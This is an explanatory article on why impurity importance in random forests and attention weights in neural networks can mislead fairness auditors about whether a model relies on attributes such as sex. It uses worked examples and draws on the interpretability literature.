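# How Built-in Importance Measures Can Mislead Auditors About What a Model Relies On

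## What importance scores measure and what an auditor needs to know

Feature importance scores rank the inputs of a machine-learning model by how much each one matters in the model. A feature is a single input, such as an applicant's income or a word in a letter. Some scores come from a separate test of the finished model. Others are built in, meaning that training or running the model already produces them and the software can report them on request. The best-known built-in measures are the impurity importance of tree-based models and the attention weights of many neural networks. People use them to explain predictions, to choose variables, and sometimes to check whether a model uses an input that it should not use.

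Suppose an auditor has to state whether a bank's loan model uses applicants' sex, and has only the chart of importance scores that the bank's software printed. Income has the longest bar, existing debt has the second longest, and the bar for sex is barely visible. Whether the chart supports the statement "the model does not use sex" depends on what the bars measure. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes five notions of relevance that are all called "importance", and a feature can be relevant under one but not another.

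### Reliance and two things that resemble it

An auditor needs to know whether a model relies on a feature, meaning that its output changes when that feature changes and the other inputs are held fixed. With the loan model, for example, the auditor can switch only the sex field on an application from female to male and run the model again. If the predicted chance of repayment changes, the model relies on sex.

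Raskutti and colleagues give the absence of reliance an exact form. A model $f$ does not depend on feature $j$ if some function $g$ that never receives the feature gives the same output for every possible input, so that $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$, where $x_{-j}$ is the input with feature $j$ left out. The matching measure is the largest change in output that altering feature $j$ alone can produce:

$$R_j = \sup_{x_{-j} = x'_{-j}} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

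Under this definition, reliance depends only on the model's function, not on the label (the outcome the model learns to predict, here repayment) or the mix of people who apply.

Association is a property of the data. A feature is associated with the label if knowing the feature helps to predict the label. Women may repay more often than men in the bank's records whether or not anyone builds a model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed how easily an explanation can switch from measuring one property to measuring the other. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. They then computed two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. The version that breaks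 the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit. The version that follows those correlations gave it credit, even though it was not an input to the model. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) makes the same distinction between "direct" and "associative" importance, and the associative kind does not show which features a model uses.

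A feature can also score as important when it is useless for predicting the label. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) describes a model that outputs $x_1 - x_2$, where the second feature is an exact copy of the first and neither is related to the label. The output changes one for one with feature 1 if feature 2 is held fixed, so scrambling feature 1 raises the model's expected squared error from 1 to 3.

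*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) discusses *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the lawsuit over race in Harvard's undergraduate admissions. Harvard's research office fitted a logistic regression to applicants' profiles and found a coefficient of −0.418 for being Asian and not low-income, with a p-value below 0.001. When Harvard's expert accounted for further variables, the effect was no longer significant. Murdoch and colleagues criticize both sides because such tests establish association at best. An auditor with access to a loan model can rerun it on the same application with a different race, which nobody could do with the admissions committee.

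The other quantity easily confused with reliance is a feature's value for accuracy. Suppose a bank stores the same salary in two columns and its model averages them. Raskutti and colleagues use this structure as a counterexample. Neither column has value for accuracy on its own, because if one were deleted, a new model could use the other and be just as accurate. The existing model still relies on both. For example, when the second column is 0, changing the first from 0 to 2 moves the output from 0 to 1.

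The usual way to measure value for accuracy within a fixed model is permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled across cases. Shuffling keeps the same set of values in the column but cuts their tie to the label and to the other features. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn it into a ratio that they call "model reliance":

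$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the data intact}}$$

Loss here means average prediction error. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means it stays the same. Despite its name, this ratio measures something narrower than reliance as defined above. For example, a model might approve every woman and refuse every man, in a population where half of each sex repays. The model is right half the time, and shuffling the sex column doesn't change that, so the ratio is 1 even though sex decides every case.

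The two ideas coincide in one situation. Vebman (2024), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, considers a model that equals the true average outcome for every combination of features, with squared error as the loss. If shuffling produces only combinations that occur in the data, it leaves the loss unchanged exactly when swapping the feature's value leaves the predictions unchanged, except in cases of probability zero. Vebman connects this result to conditional statistical parity, a fairness standard that amounts to blindness to the sensitive attribute. A bank's fitted model only approximates the true averages, so the proof does not automatically apply to it.

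An auditor should also decide whether reliance is the right question. In the scheme of Raskutti and colleagues, demographic parity requires that predictions be statistically independent of the protected attribute, and equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same true outcome. Both criteria concern association between the attribute and the predictions, so a model that never receives sex as an input can fail either one.

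### Decision trees, random forests and impurity importance

A decision tree is a sequence of tests, each on one feature, such as "is income below 30,000?". An applicant passes down the branches to a leaf, and the leaf holds the prediction. Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, describe the standard training rule: at each branching point, or node, the algorithm picks the test that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels are. According to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), the usual choices for classification are Shannon entropy and the Gini index. The Gini impurity of a node is

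$$i = \sum_c p_c (1 - p_c)$$

where $p_c$ is the fraction of cases at the node that belong to class $c$. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (2022) offers a plain reading: a case of class $c$ has impurity $1 - p_c$, and the node's impurity is the average over its cases. A node where everyone repaid has impurity 0. With two classes the maximum is 0.5, at an even mix.

In a group of 100 past applicants, half of whom repaid, the impurity is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The tree splits them by income. The higher-income branch holds 60 people, of whom 45 repaid, and its impurity is 0.375. The lower-income branch holds 40 people, of whom 5 repaid, and its impurity is 0.21875. Weighted by the size of the branches, the impurity after the split is 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.21875 = 0.3125. The split lowers impurity by 0.1875, and this reduction counts toward income's importance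 score.

A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. Each tree trains on its own random resample of the data, and at each node the algorithm considers only a random handful of the features, which keeps the trees from all looking alike. Impurity importance, or mean decrease in impurity (MDI), adds up a feature's credits over the whole forest. In the notation of Louppe and colleagues,

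$$\text{MDI}(X_m) = \frac{1}{N_T} \sum_{T} \; \sum_{t \in T:\, v(s_t) = X_m} p(t)\, \Delta i(s_t, t)$$

Here $N_T$ is the number of trees, the inner sum runs over the nodes $t$ of tree $T$ whose split $s_t$ uses feature $X_m$, $\Delta i$ is the drop in impurity at the node, and $p(t)$ is the share of training cases that reach it.

The factor $p(t)$ lowers the score of a split that only some cases reach. Suppose the tree next splits the 60 higher-income applicants by sex, and that 27 of the 30 women repaid but only 18 of the 30 men. The new branches have impurities of 0.18 and 0.48, which average to 0.33, a drop of 0.045 from 0.375. Only 60% of the cases reach this node, so sex gets a score of 0.6 × 0.045 = 0.027. Income's score is about seven times as large, so sex would look minor on a chart. But if the bank approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 0.7, every woman in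 this branch gets a loan (her leaf predicts 0.9) and every man is refused (his predicts 0.6). Switching the sex field reverses the decision for all 60 applicants. MDI measures how well the split sorts the training labels, not how much it changes the model's output.

### Attention weights

Attention weights belong to neural networks, most often networks that process text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out a common form. An encoder turns each of the $T$ words of a text into a vector $h_t$, the word's representation. A scoring function compares each vector with a query vector and returns a score $s_t$. The softmax function then converts the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the vectors:

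$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{s_k}}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A final layer computes the prediction from $h_\alpha$.

Researchers still dispute whether these weights show importance. People read them that way because a word with a weight of 0.67 supplies two thirds of the mixture, so it seems responsible for the result. Jain and Wallace show the heatmap of a negative film review in which the word "waste" stands out, and a reader would readily conclude that "waste" made the model call the review negative. They quote an earlier paper that states the common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Their own paper, "Attention is not Explanation", takes the opposing view.

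### Why built-in scores are cheap and persuasive

Neither score requires extra computation. A tree has to compute impurity drops to choose its splits, so training calculates the importance implicitly, as *Single Sample Feature Importance* (2019) points out. An attention layer has to compute its weights to produce its output. *Feature importances with a forest of trees*, a tutorial for the widely used software library scikit-learn, compares MDI with permutation importance on an artificial data set of 1,000 cases and ten features. Reading MDI off a fitted forest took 0.006 seconds, while permutation importance took 0.486 seconds because the forest had to make new predictions for ten shuffles of each feature. Both methods identified the three features that carried information. The tutorial also warns of a known bias in MDI, which can mislead for features with many distinct values.

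Half a second is short, but permutation takes longer as the number of features and the size of the model grow, while the built-in score needs almost no extra computation. The built-in score also looks convincing because it comes from inside the model and gives one non-negative number per input, ready to plot. The research literature sometimes presents it as the answer to the auditor's question. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) asks "which features does a RF [random forest] rely on for prediction?" and introduces MDI as one of the most widely used measures for answering this, before discussing its faults. Raskutti and colleagues list the notion of relevance behind each of fourteen methods and enter "unclear" for MDI. They argue that it can reflect association, redundancy among features and the details of how the algorithm picks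 its splits, all in one number.

What both scores lack is an experiment. Nobody changes an input and observes the output.

### Measures that test the model

Permutation importance does change the model's input, but it measures only the effect on accuracy, so it misses changes in output that leave accuracy the same. Its result also depends on the kind of change. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, treats measures of this family as measuring reliance under a particular intervention, such as shuffling or refitting, and distinguishes that reliance from statistical dependence in general.

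Gradients come closer to the definition of reliance. The gradient with respect to a feature, $\partial f / \partial x_j$, is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. Computing it requires no labels. But it describes the model at only one point, and a model can be flat around one applicant and steep around another. Raskutti and colleagues saw this in a network that reads handwritten digits. For the images that the network classified most confidently, the gradients were close to zero across the picture because the output had already reached its maximum. The gradients were large at points between a blank image and the digit. A field such as sex can't change slightly, so an auditor would switch its value instead.

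Ablation means removing or masking an input, or an internal component of the model, and measuring how the output changes. The simplest version for text, which Jain and Wallace use, is to delete one word at a time and compare the new prediction with the old. A more drastic version deletes a column from the data and trains a new model without it. This avoids running the old model on the odd combinations of inputs that shuffling can create, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) includes it among the alternatives to plain shuffling. The drawback for an audit is that the retrained model is not the one the bank uses. Retraining and shuffling can also rank features differently, even on simple data. When Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals, the two methods put the leading features in different orders.

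### Prohibited cues, deceptive cues and the two audit errors

Auditors look for two sorts of unwanted input. A prohibited cue is a feature that law or policy forbids a model to use, such as race in lending. Murdoch and colleagues describe a report in which race had the largest importance score in a classifier that predicted whether a "Mr. Z" was likely to be arrested. A deceptive cue, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a legitimate reason for it. A standard example is a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, which predicts disease if that hospital treats sicker patients.

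Murdoch and colleagues also retell a medical example. Researchers trained a model on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at highest risk first. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthma in fact raises the risk, but the patients with asthma in those records had received aggressive and effective care. If hospitals had used the model for triage, it would have given patients with asthma low priority. The researchers caught the problem because they had chosen a type of model that let them plot the effect of each feature separately.

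Auditors need to search for the two kinds of cue somewhat differently. They know which prohibited cues to look for, and even slight use of one may break the rule. A deceptive cue may be something nobody thought to list, and good accuracy doesn't rule it out, because the pattern does hold in the data. On the pneumonia records, a test of how much each feature contributes to accuracy could correctly rate asthma as useful.

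In either search, the auditor can make a false clearance, finding that a model does not use a cue when it does, or a false alarm, finding that it uses a cue when it does not. Clearing the loan tree above because of a short bar would be a false clearance, and men with good incomes would go on being refused loans. Taking the Shapley credit for body mass index as proof of use would be a false alarm, because that model has no such input. For this reason, Murdoch and colleagues hold that fairness audits can put particular weight on "descriptive accuracy", which is how well an interpretation captures what the model itself has learned.

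Certifying that a model does not use sex takes more evidence than showing that it does. An auditor can show that it does with one pair of applications that differ only in sex but produce different outputs. To certify that it does not, the auditor has to rule out every such pair. With twenty other yes/no fields, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, pairs to check, and real applications have more fields and more possible values per field. Random checks help, but they can miss rare cases. If switching sex changes the output for one applicant in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 will include none of those applicants about 5% of the time.

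Averaging makes an auditor's task even harder because it can hide effects on individuals. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two independent features, the second of which averages zero. Changing the first feature has no effect on the model's average output across the population, but it changes the output for almost every individual. Similarly, a loan model that favoured women among the young and men among the old could pass a test based on averages.

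An auditor with the model file can sometimes tell from the model's structure whether its output depends directly on a prohibited feature. If no split in any tree of a forest tests sex, for example, switching the sex field cannot change the output. But the model may still use a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about the prohibited one, to the same effect.

Careful analysts who don't have the model file make weaker claims. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, but could not query it. They used its published scores and a broad class of models that imitate them. They had to assume that at least one good imitation relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This finding is about how those factors rank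 against others, so it would still hold if the tool scored two otherwise identical defendants differently because of their race.

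## What mathematics shows about impurity importance

Louppe and colleagues proved the most favourable theorem about impurity importance. With unlimited data, and trees that pick their features at random, a feature scores zero if and only if it carries no information about the label. Real forests learn from limited data and use the labels to pick their splits, and both differences change what a low score means.

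### Random trees with unlimited data

The theorem covers features with a finite number of values and an unusual kind of tree. At each node, a "totally randomized" tree picks any feature that the branch has not yet tested, whether or not it helps, and makes one new branch for each of its values. It stops only when every branch has tested all $p$ features. For infinitely many such trees and infinitely many training cases, the score of feature $X_m$ is

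$$\text{MDI}(X_m) = \sum_{k=0}^{p-1} \frac{1}{\binom{p}{k}(p-k)} \sum_{|B|=k} I(X_m; Y \mid B)$$

Here $B$ runs over all sets of $k$ other features. The term $I(X_m; Y \mid B)$ is conditional mutual information, the uncertainty about the label $Y$, in bits, that the feature removes for someone who already knows the features in $B$. The formula averages this quantity over every context in which a tree could test the feature. No term can be negative, so a score of zero means that the feature adds no information about the label, alone or combined with other features. Louppe and colleagues call such a feature irrelevant and show that adding irrelevant features leaves the other scores unchanged. The results also hold when the Gini index or variance replaces entropy.

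In this setting, a score of zero would show that the forest does not rely on a feature. Each leaf holds one exact combination of feature values, so the forest outputs the true probability of repayment for that combination. If sex is irrelevant, this probability is the same for a man and a woman who match on every other feature, so switching the sex field does not change the forest's output.

Even here, a feature can have a positive score when the model does not rely on it. Louppe and colleagues consider a label that feature 1 determines completely, and a feature 2 that is a slightly noisy copy of feature 1. Suppose feature 1 is a fair coin flip and the copy agrees with it 99% of the time. The formula gives feature 1 a score of 0.54 bits and the copy 0.46. But every leaf fixes the value of feature 1, which determines the label, so changing the copy alone never changes the output. An auditor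 who took the copy's score as proof of use would wrongly conclude that the model relies on it.

For standard random forests, Scornet (2020) proved in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that MDI approaches the variance of each feature's effect under stronger conditions. The features must be independent, and the target must be a number that is the sum of separate effects, one per feature, plus noise. For example, if the target is $3x_1 + x_2$ and both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores approach 0.75 and 0.083, which ranks them correctly. The proof covers continuous features, and Scornet notes that extending it to classification is not straightforward.

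Even in this favourable case, the variance of an effect depends on how many people it applies to as well as on its size. By the same arithmetic, an effect of $a$ points that applies to a share $q$ of people has a variance of $q(1-q)a^2$. Suppose a scoring model deducts 10 points from members of a minority that makes up 1% of applicants, and adds 2 points for owning a car, which half of them do. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99 for the minority attribute and 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 for car ownership. The minority attribute therefore ranks second, although its effect is five times as large, because few applicants have it.

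### How noise earns credit

With limited data, useless features no longer score zero. If impurity is the variance of the labels, a split lowers it by

$$\Delta = p_L \, p_R \, (\bar{y}_L - \bar{y}_R)^2$$

where $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the shares of cases that go left and right, and $\bar{y}_L$ and $\bar{y}_R$ are the average labels on each side. A square cannot be negative. It is zero only if the two averages are exactly equal, which rarely happens by luck. A split on the last digit of the application number will therefore nearly always earn some credit, and no later split takes it back. As Li and colleagues point out, growing a tree deeper can raise a feature's MDI but can never lower it.

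The expected MDI credit is easy to work out for a tree that picks its splits without using the labels. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and there are $n$ training cases. Splitting a node with $N$ cases reduces impurity by $\sigma^2/N$ on average. MDI weights this drop by the node's share of the cases, $N/n$, so the expected credit is $\sigma^2/n$ for every split, wherever it is in the tree. If 1,000 applicants each repay or default at random with equal probability, the variance is 0.25 and the expected credit per split is 0.00025. A tree that separates all 1,000 applicants makes 999 splits, so the credit adds up to 0.24975 on average, nearly the whole variance.

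Li and colleagues state that if all the features are noise and any tree is grown until every leaf is pure, its importance scores add up to exactly the sample variance of the labels. The tree has memorized its training data, so the scores attribute all the variation in the labels to features that predict nothing.

The credit given to noise features misleads a scientist who is looking for predictors of repayment. For an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on, the credit has some basis, because a tree that has memorized noise does change its output when the noise features change. It can still mislead the auditor, because it lengthens the other bars on the chart and makes the bar for sex look shorter by comparison.

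Li and colleagues also derived a limit on the noise credit. Let $G_0(T)$ be the sum of the MDI scores of all noise features in tree $T$. Among all trees with depth at most $d$ and at least $m$ cases in every leaf, the worst one satisfies, in expectation,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_T G_0(T)\right] \le C \, \frac{d \log(np)}{m}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $p$ the number of features and $C$ a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The proof assumes that each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the noise features are independent of one another and of the relevant ones. The label has to be a bounded function of the relevant features plus Gaussian noise.

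The proof treats each node as a box in the space of features, such as "income between 20,000 and 30,000 and age over 40". In a box with many cases, the averages on the two sides of a useless split are close together, and the chance of a large drop in impurity shrinks exponentially with the number of cases. But a tree can choose among many boxes, so the proof must bound the largest drop across all of them. Two boxes that contain the same cases count as one, which leaves at most $(np)^d$ different boxes. The bound grows with the logarithm of that number, $d \log(np)$, and is divided by $m$, the minimum number of cases per box.

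The minimum leaf size therefore matters far more than the number of features, which appears only inside the logarithm. With 1,000 applicants and 20 features, $\log(np)$ is about 9.9. A balanced tree with single-case leaves has a depth of about 10, so the bound is about $99C$. If every leaf must hold 100 cases, the depth falls to about 3 and the bound to about $0.3C$, more than 300 times lower. Li and colleagues also proved a lower limit for pure noise. Once leaves are reasonably large, the worst tree gives noise features an expected importance of at least $\log p/(Cm)$. This limit also shrinks as leaves grow, so the dependence on leaf size is not a by-product of a loose proof. Random forests usually grow deep trees with tiny leaves, where the bound is weakest. Scornet's analysis leads to the same advice not to measure importance with fully grown forests, because the results are inaccurate.

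An auditor cannot turn the bound into a cut-off, because $C$ is unknown. The bound also limits the scores of useless features only. It sets no minimum score for a feature that the model uses, and larger leaves can lower that feature's score too.

### Scoring a tree on the data that built it

Li and colleagues found a second way to write MDI that makes the source of the noise credit visible. Take one training case and follow it down the tree. The prediction starts at the average label of all cases. Each split moves the case to a smaller group with a different average, and the formula assigns this change to the feature that the split tests. The sum of the changes for feature $k$ is its contribution, $f_k(x)$. MDI for a single tree is then

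$$\text{MDI}(k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_k(x_i) \, y_i$$

Since the contributions average zero over the training cases, this is the covariance between the feature's contribution and the label.

We can check the formula on the loan tree from the previous section, which has 100 applicants. Income contributes 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25 in the higher-income branch, where 45 people repaid, and 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375 in the lower-income branch, where 5 did. Only those who repaid have a label of 1, so the formula gives (45 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.375)/100 = 0.09375. The earlier calculation gave 0.1875, twice as much, because with two classes the Gini impurity is twice the variance. For sex, the formula gives (27 × 0.15 − 18 × 0.15)/100 = 0.0135, again half of the earlier 0.027.

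The algorithm used the labels $y_i$ in this covariance to build $f_k$, so a tree that has memorized them will show a strong covariance even if the features are random numbers. For new applicants, the covariance for a noise feature would be close to zero. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) gives the same diagnosis, and both papers propose corrected measures that use cases the tree did not train on.

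### Counting the possible splits

Noise credit varies across features because some offer more ways to split the cases at a node than others. A yes/no feature allows only one split. An ordered feature with $v$ distinct values allows $v - 1$, so a continuous one allows up to $n - 1$. An unordered feature with $v$ categories allows $2^{v-1} - 1$, because any group of categories can go left and the rest right.

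| Feature | Possible splits at the first node |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1 |
| Age in whole years, 18 to 90 | 72 |
| Income, 1,000 applicants with different incomes | 999 |
| 4 unordered categories | 7 |
| 20 unordered categories | 524,287 |

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) use simulations to confirm that MDI favours features with many values, and they attribute this to the number of candidate splits such features offer. The algorithm keeps the best split, so a feature with more candidates is more likely to win by chance, as in multiple testing. If a useless split has a 5% chance of looking impressive, the best of 20 independent ones has a 64% chance. The real advantage is smaller than the raw counts suggest, because neighbouring cut points separate nearly the same cases and so are far from independent.

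*Understanding Random Forests* disputes that this contest is the main cause. The same preference appears in trees that pick their features at random, where no contest takes place. The thesis instead blames the small number of cases at most nodes. For a feature with $v$ values that is unrelated to a label with $c$ classes, the information that a node with $N$ cases will seem to contain is on average about

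$$\frac{(v-1)(c-1)}{2N \ln 2}$$

bits, although the true amount is zero. With a yes/no label and 100 cases, that is 0.007 bits for a binary feature and 0.137 bits for one with 20 values. The factor $v - 1$ is also the number of two-way splits needed to separate $v$ values, which fits the earlier result that every random split earns the same noise credit on average. A tree can usefully test sex only once on any branch, since afterwards everyone at the node has the same sex. It can test income again and again.

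The two explanations are compatible. Small nodes exaggerate the gain from many-valued features, and choosing the split with the largest gain then favors the features whose gains are most exaggerated. The thesis describes its chapter on the subject as exploratory, but the bound of Li and colleagues suggests the same. If every feature has a limited number of categories, $n$ drops out of the logarithm and the bound falls to $C d \log(p)/m$.

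The preference does not always hold, and the thesis constructs a counterexample. One feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the label is 0 for the first value and 1 for the other two. A second, binary feature copies the label, so both features predict it perfectly. But in trees with random cut points, a split on the first feature may fall between 1 and 2, which does not fully separate the labels, and the binary feature can then get credit for the remaining impurity reduction. The binary feature has an importance of 0.541, and the three-valued feature 0.375.

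### Why the bars for protected attributes tend to be short

Many protected attributes, such as sex or disability status, have only a few values, while income, debt and account age have hundreds. The bias therefore tends to push protected attributes down the ranking, which makes an auditor more likely to conclude wrongly that the model doesn't rely on them.

Impurity importance can rank useless features above a predictive one. Suppose 10,000 applicants, half of them women, apply for loans, and 55% of the women repay but only 45% of the men. The bank also records ten continuous features that have nothing to do with repayment. A single tree that considers every feature at every node would split on sex first, because a chance pattern in so large a group is unlikely to match a real gap of ten percentage points. That split gives sex an importance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.0025. The tree cannot split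 on sex again, because each branch now contains only one sex. If it keeps growing until every leaf is pure, the total importance must equal the variance of the labels, 0.25, so the ten useless features share the remaining 0.2475 and average about 0.025 each, ten times the score of sex.

Sex would thus come last on the chart, although it is the only feature really related to repayment and the model relies on it heavily. Switching the sex field sends an application into the other half of the tree, which has memorized different people's outcomes, and reverses the prediction about half the time. The contrast would be less stark in a forest. Its trees consider only some of the features at each node, so many of them would test sex lower down, where it too gets credit for fitting noise.

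Some sensitive features have many values, such as age or a postcode, which can act as a proxy for race. Deceptive cues also differ in how many values they have. A hospital's watermark on an X-ray is either present or absent, while a patient number is different for everyone, so MDI would tend to understate the importance of the watermark and overstate that of the number. How a bank stores an attribute also matters. If it records race as five yes/no columns, the importance chart shows five short bars instead of one longer bar, and an auditor who looks at them one at a time may dismiss all five. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter to a journal's editor, argues that nobody should recommend the Gini version of MDI to applied researchers because of the cut-point bias.

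### How correlated features share credit or hide one another

Splitting race into columns is one example of a wider problem. If two columns carry the same information, a tree can use either, so each gets only part of the credit. *Understanding Random Forests* gives the exact reduction for totally randomized trees with unlimited data. Adding a copy of a feature multiplies each term of the feature's score by $(p-k)/(p+1)$, where $p$ is the original number of features and $k$ is the number already tested on the branch. For a model with a single feature, this halves the score. With more features, the loss is small for tests near the top of the tree and large for tests near the bottom.

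The thesis applies the result to a standard exercise, recognizing a digit from the seven segments of an electronic display. The lower-left segment has the highest score of the seven. Adding five or more copies of it makes its own score the lowest of all. The segment is as informative as before, but the forest now spreads its use across the segment and its copies. An auditor who read each score separately could conclude that the forest doesn't rely much on any of them.

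Masking is a different effect that arises because ordinary trees choose the best available split. In the earlier example of the coin flip and its noisy copy, a tree that can split on either feature always splits on the original first. That split determines the label, so the copy's score drops from 0.46 to zero. Zero is correct as a measure of reliance, since the copy has no influence on that tree's output. But it doesn't mean the copy holds no information about the label, and if the copy were sex, the original could serve as its proxy.

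Masking also makes a feature's score depend on the other features in the table. In a random forest, the copy can be used before the original when the original is not among the few features considered at a node. Louppe and colleagues point out that adding a useless third feature makes this more likely and therefore raises the copy's score. In the display exercise, choosing the best of all seven segments at each node instead of choosing at random raised the lower-left segment's score from 0.66 to 0.84 bits on the same data. It cut the top segment's score from 0.41 to 0.31 bits, moving that segment from fifth place to sixth.

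Correlation can also raise importance scores. Suppose a credit score adds one point for each of three yes/no features, each of which is true for half of the applicants. The first two features agree for 90% of people, and the third is independent of both. A tree that splits on the first feature first separates two groups whose average credit scores differ by 1.8 points, because people who have the first feature usually have the second too. The first feature gets an importance of 0.25 × 1.8² = 0.81, the second gets 0.09, and the third gets 0.25. The first feature's importance is nine times the second's, although all three features have the same effect on the output. In trees that split on the second feature first, the figures for the first two features are swapped. Averaged over both kinds of tree, the correlated features get 0.45 each, still well above the independent feature's 0.25.

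Scornet also writes that trees are more likely to choose correlated features, which then get a higher MDI than independent ones. Averaging over many trees makes the result more stable but does not remove this increase. An auditor who knows only that sex is correlated with other features therefore can't tell whether its score is too high or too low.

### When a feature matters more and scores less

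The failures described so far come from noise or correlation. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example with neither. Two small trees predict the risk of a disease from fever and cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and the predictions are exactly right.

| Fever | Cough | Output of model A | Output of model B |
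|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 90 |

Model A outputs 80 if both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 20, with a variance of 1,200. The tree splits on fever first. Without fever the output is always 0, and with fever it is either 0 or 80, with a variance of 1,600. Each branch holds half of the cases, so the average variance after the split is 800, and fever's importance is 1,200 − 800 = 400. The tree then splits the fever branch on cough, which removes the remaining variance and gives cough an importance of 800.

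Model B is the same except that it adds 10 whenever cough is present, and its tree splits on cough first. The average output is now 25 and the variance is 1,425. Without cough the output is always 0, and with cough it is 10 or 90, which again has a variance of 1,600. The first split reduces the variance to an average of 800, so cough's importance is 625. Fever, the second split, has an importance of 800.

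Cough matters more in model B than in model A. With fever present, adding a cough raises the output by 90, up from 80. Without fever, it raises the output by 10, up from 0. The effect of fever is the same in both models. Yet the credit for cough falls from 800 to 625, while the credit for fever rises from 400 to 800. Lundberg and colleagues call a measure inconsistent if a model can change to rely more on a feature while that feature's score falls. In an earlier version of the argument, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) note that popular software packages for tree ensembles used this kind of score by default.

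The order of the splits causes this, because the two symptoms act together and the one tested second gets most of the credit for their joint effect. In model A the symptoms play identical parts, but one gets twice the credit of the other. If model B's tree had tested fever first, fever would have earned 400 and cough 1,025. Averaged over both orders, cough rises from 600 in model A to 825 in model B, and fever stays at 600, as it should. If both features were available, a standard algorithm would always split on cough first in model B, because cough offers the larger first gain, so it would not average the two orders.

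This can mislead an auditor who compares two versions of a model. Suppose cough were a prohibited cue and the bank or hospital had promised to reduce its influence. Cough's reported importance would fall from 67% of the total to 44%, even though its true influence had increased.

Lundberg and colleagues propose Shapley values as the remedy because these average over all orders in which the features could enter. They also find that permutation importance ranks cough above fever in model B. However, averaging over orders does not correct for noise. Li and colleagues found, as did Loecher, that Shapley values for trees still favour features with many values when the calculation includes the training data.

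In the most extreme case, the feature that the tree tests first has an importance of zero. Suppose a model approves loans only for young women and older men, and the four groups are of equal size. Half of the women and half of the men get loans, so a first split on sex leaves the variance at 0.25. Splitting each branch by age then reduces the variance to zero. Age therefore scores 0.25 and sex scores zero, although switching the sex field reverses every decision. A tree that splits on age first gives the opposite scores, and a forest with equal numbers of both kinds of tree gives each feature 0.125.

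## What mathematics shows about attention weights

A low attention weight on a word would be evidence that the model doesn't rely on it only if a low weight meant that changing the word barely changes the output. The weight may not reflect that effect, for four reasons: the effect also depends on the vectors that the weights multiply, earlier layers have already mixed information from different words, different weights can produce the same output, and a word can affect the output through many other parts of the network.

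### The vector behind the weight

Before an attention layer computes its weighted sum, it turns each word's representation into another vector, the value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the representation of word $j$, $f(x_j)$ is its value vector and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its weight. A large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing.

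Suppose a text has two words whose value vectors point in the same direction, with lengths of 0.1 and 3, and the layer gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. They contribute 0.09 and 0.30 to an output of length 0.39, so the second word supplies 77% of the output with a tenth of the attention. If the vectors pointed in opposite directions, the first word's contribution would cancel part of the second's, and the output would have a length of only 0.21.

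Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of value vectors in BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 heads, which each calculate their own attention weights. BERT reads text as tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and adds special tokens at the start of the text and at the end of each passage. On 992 extracts from Wikipedia, the special tokens and punctuation received large weights but contributed little, because their value vectors were short. For the token that marks the end of a passage, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69.

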